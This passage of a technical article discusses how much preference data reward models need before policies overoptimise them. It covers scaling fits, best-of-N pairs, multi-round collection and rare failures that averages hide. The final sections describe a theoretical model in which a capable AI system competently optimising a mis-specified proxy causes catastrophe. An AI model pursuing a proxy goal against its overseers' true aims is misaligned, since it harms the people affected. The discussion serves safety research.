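| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
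| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, the predicted curve had an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. The gain does not grow in proportion to M, or even to √M. The fit remains good down to 600 comparisons, with no obvious sign of the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw at 2,000.

The evidence for the square root is weaker, since a plain log M curve fits almost as well. If the two curves are matched at both ends of the tested range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but did not distinguish the curves for the smallest proxy. The curves differ more in their predictions for larger datasets. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add about 59% of the rise seen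 in the experiment under the square root, and about 74% under log M.

The fits test only the shape of the curve, not how close the proxies came to the theoretical limit, because each fit has a free starting level and slope and none includes p. The experiment also departed from the theory's assumptions. The theory treats rewards as independent, so a comparison provides information only about the two responses in it, whereas the proxies were tested on new prompts and had to generalise to responses they had never seen. The gold scores were also not normally distributed, and were skewed towards low values in the four prompts that the team examined. The formula may still describe real data well, but the proof does not explain why.

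### What the experiment held fixed

Every prompt in the experiment came with 300 comparisons, so the team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest. The number of comparisons and the number of prompts therefore rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Results from Hou and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit came from adding prompts. If so, a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts should expect a smaller benefit than the curve predicts.

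The curve could also underestimate how much optimisation a small, varied dataset supports. At 10,000 comparisons, the proxies' training data covered only about 33 prompts. HelpSteer2 spreads a similar number of comparisons over about ten thousand prompts, so it may support considerably more optimisation than the curve suggests for its size.

The labels came from a model, and even the noisy ones contained only random errors, which more data averages out. If human labels shared a systematic bias, the policy could stop improving much earlier than the formula predicts.

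The experiment also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy without training one. The same Qwen3 model wrote the responses for both training and testing, so the proxies always scored text similar to their training data, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. Hou and colleagues found that the gains from training a policy were much smaller than those from best-of-N with the same reward models. As their policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, the average gain from reinforcement learning against a 32-billion-parameter reward model fell from 4.4% to 1.9%. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences, policy training and adaptive data collection among the subjects for future work.

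### When M is a poor measure of the data

The formula counts every comparison equally, but experiments on active selection by Melikidze and colleagues showed that some are more informative than others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied pairs that match the best of N sampled responses with a random one of the others. With prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 of these pairs, each built from 16 samples, produced a reward model as accurate as one trained on 8,192 ordinary pairs.

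Pairs built from eight samples have wider gaps between responses, which makes each pair easier to learn from, but they leave out comparisons between middling responses. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10% higher with ordinary pairs than with pairs built from eight samples. On the real data, ordinary pairs eventually matched the eight-sample pairs but never exceeded them.

Training on fewer pairs does not necessarily require fewer judgements from annotators. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues estimate four, but that is the number of rounds. Building the 2,048 pairs this way would take about 31,000 judgements, nearly four times as many as the ordinary pairs needed. The method saves labelling work only if annotators can pick the best of 16 responses without comparing them two at a time.

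Collecting the comparisons in several rounds may make a larger difference. Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to k rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model in each. If d is the total distance travelled, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

According to this formula, the peak is k times as high and k times as far from the initial policy. Four rounds of 10,000 comparisons would therefore quadruple the peak, if each new reward model is as good as the last. Putting all 40,000 comparisons into one dataset would raise the data limit in Aouad and colleagues' theory by only about 20% if p = 0.001. This contrast is rough because the two formulas rest on different assumptions. Gao and colleagues also did not test the extension, and they expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Still,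 the contrast suggests that the slow growth with M applies mainly to data collected all at once. Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes the data is collected this way, since the choice of pairs cannot depend on anything learned about the rewards.

### What an average gain hides

The gains in these formulas are averages, so they can be high even when a few responses are disastrous. Suppose optimisation improves the response by 3σ on 999 prompts out of 1,000 but makes it 30σ worse on the remaining one. The average gain is still 2.97σ. A test on 128 random prompts, the number Aouad and colleagues used, would have an 88% chance of missing the failure.

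A single KL budget can suit most prompts but be wrong for a few. With a million comparisons and p = 0.001, the rule sets the budget at 6.9. For an unusual kind of request with p of only one in a million, the data limit falls from 3.9σ to 1.5σ and log(pM) falls to zero, so by the same rule the policy should not optimise at all on these requests. Best-of-2,700 would suit the common prompts but expose the rare ones to the reward model's errors. Because they are rare, the harm would hardly change the average that the developer used to choose N.

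*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a related model of a very capable system that acts in the world and is judged by the outcome. Average performance can collapse in this model, whereas Aouad and colleagues assume that a response missing from the data is, on average, as good as one from the initial policy, so ignorance does no harm. In Marklund and colleagues' model, random behaviour is fairly safe because it rarely achieves anything drastic, but competently pursuing the wrong goal usually leads to a much worse outcome.

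They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain if the system optimises it without limit and the expected result has to stay above a safety threshold. The answer is at least

D/a bits.

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the system could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of optimising an arbitrary goal. Dividing by a makes the requirement large because the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes in case some turn out to be impossible.

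Suppose the best outcome scores 1, optimising an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and the threshold is 0.5. D is then about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison's label carries at most one bit, so at least 2.3 million comparisons are needed, and more if the information in them overlaps.

The result depends heavily on how well the system can generalise. The basic theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the amount of data required could still be enormous. Neither version captures the less orderly ways in which real reward models generalise. A single chat response can also do much less harm than the systems Marklund and colleagues have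 in mind, such as a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid.

Their remedy is to limit the optimisation. They prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the best uninformed behaviour if optimisation pressure is low enough, but the proof gives developers no way to calculate that level from the number of comparisons.
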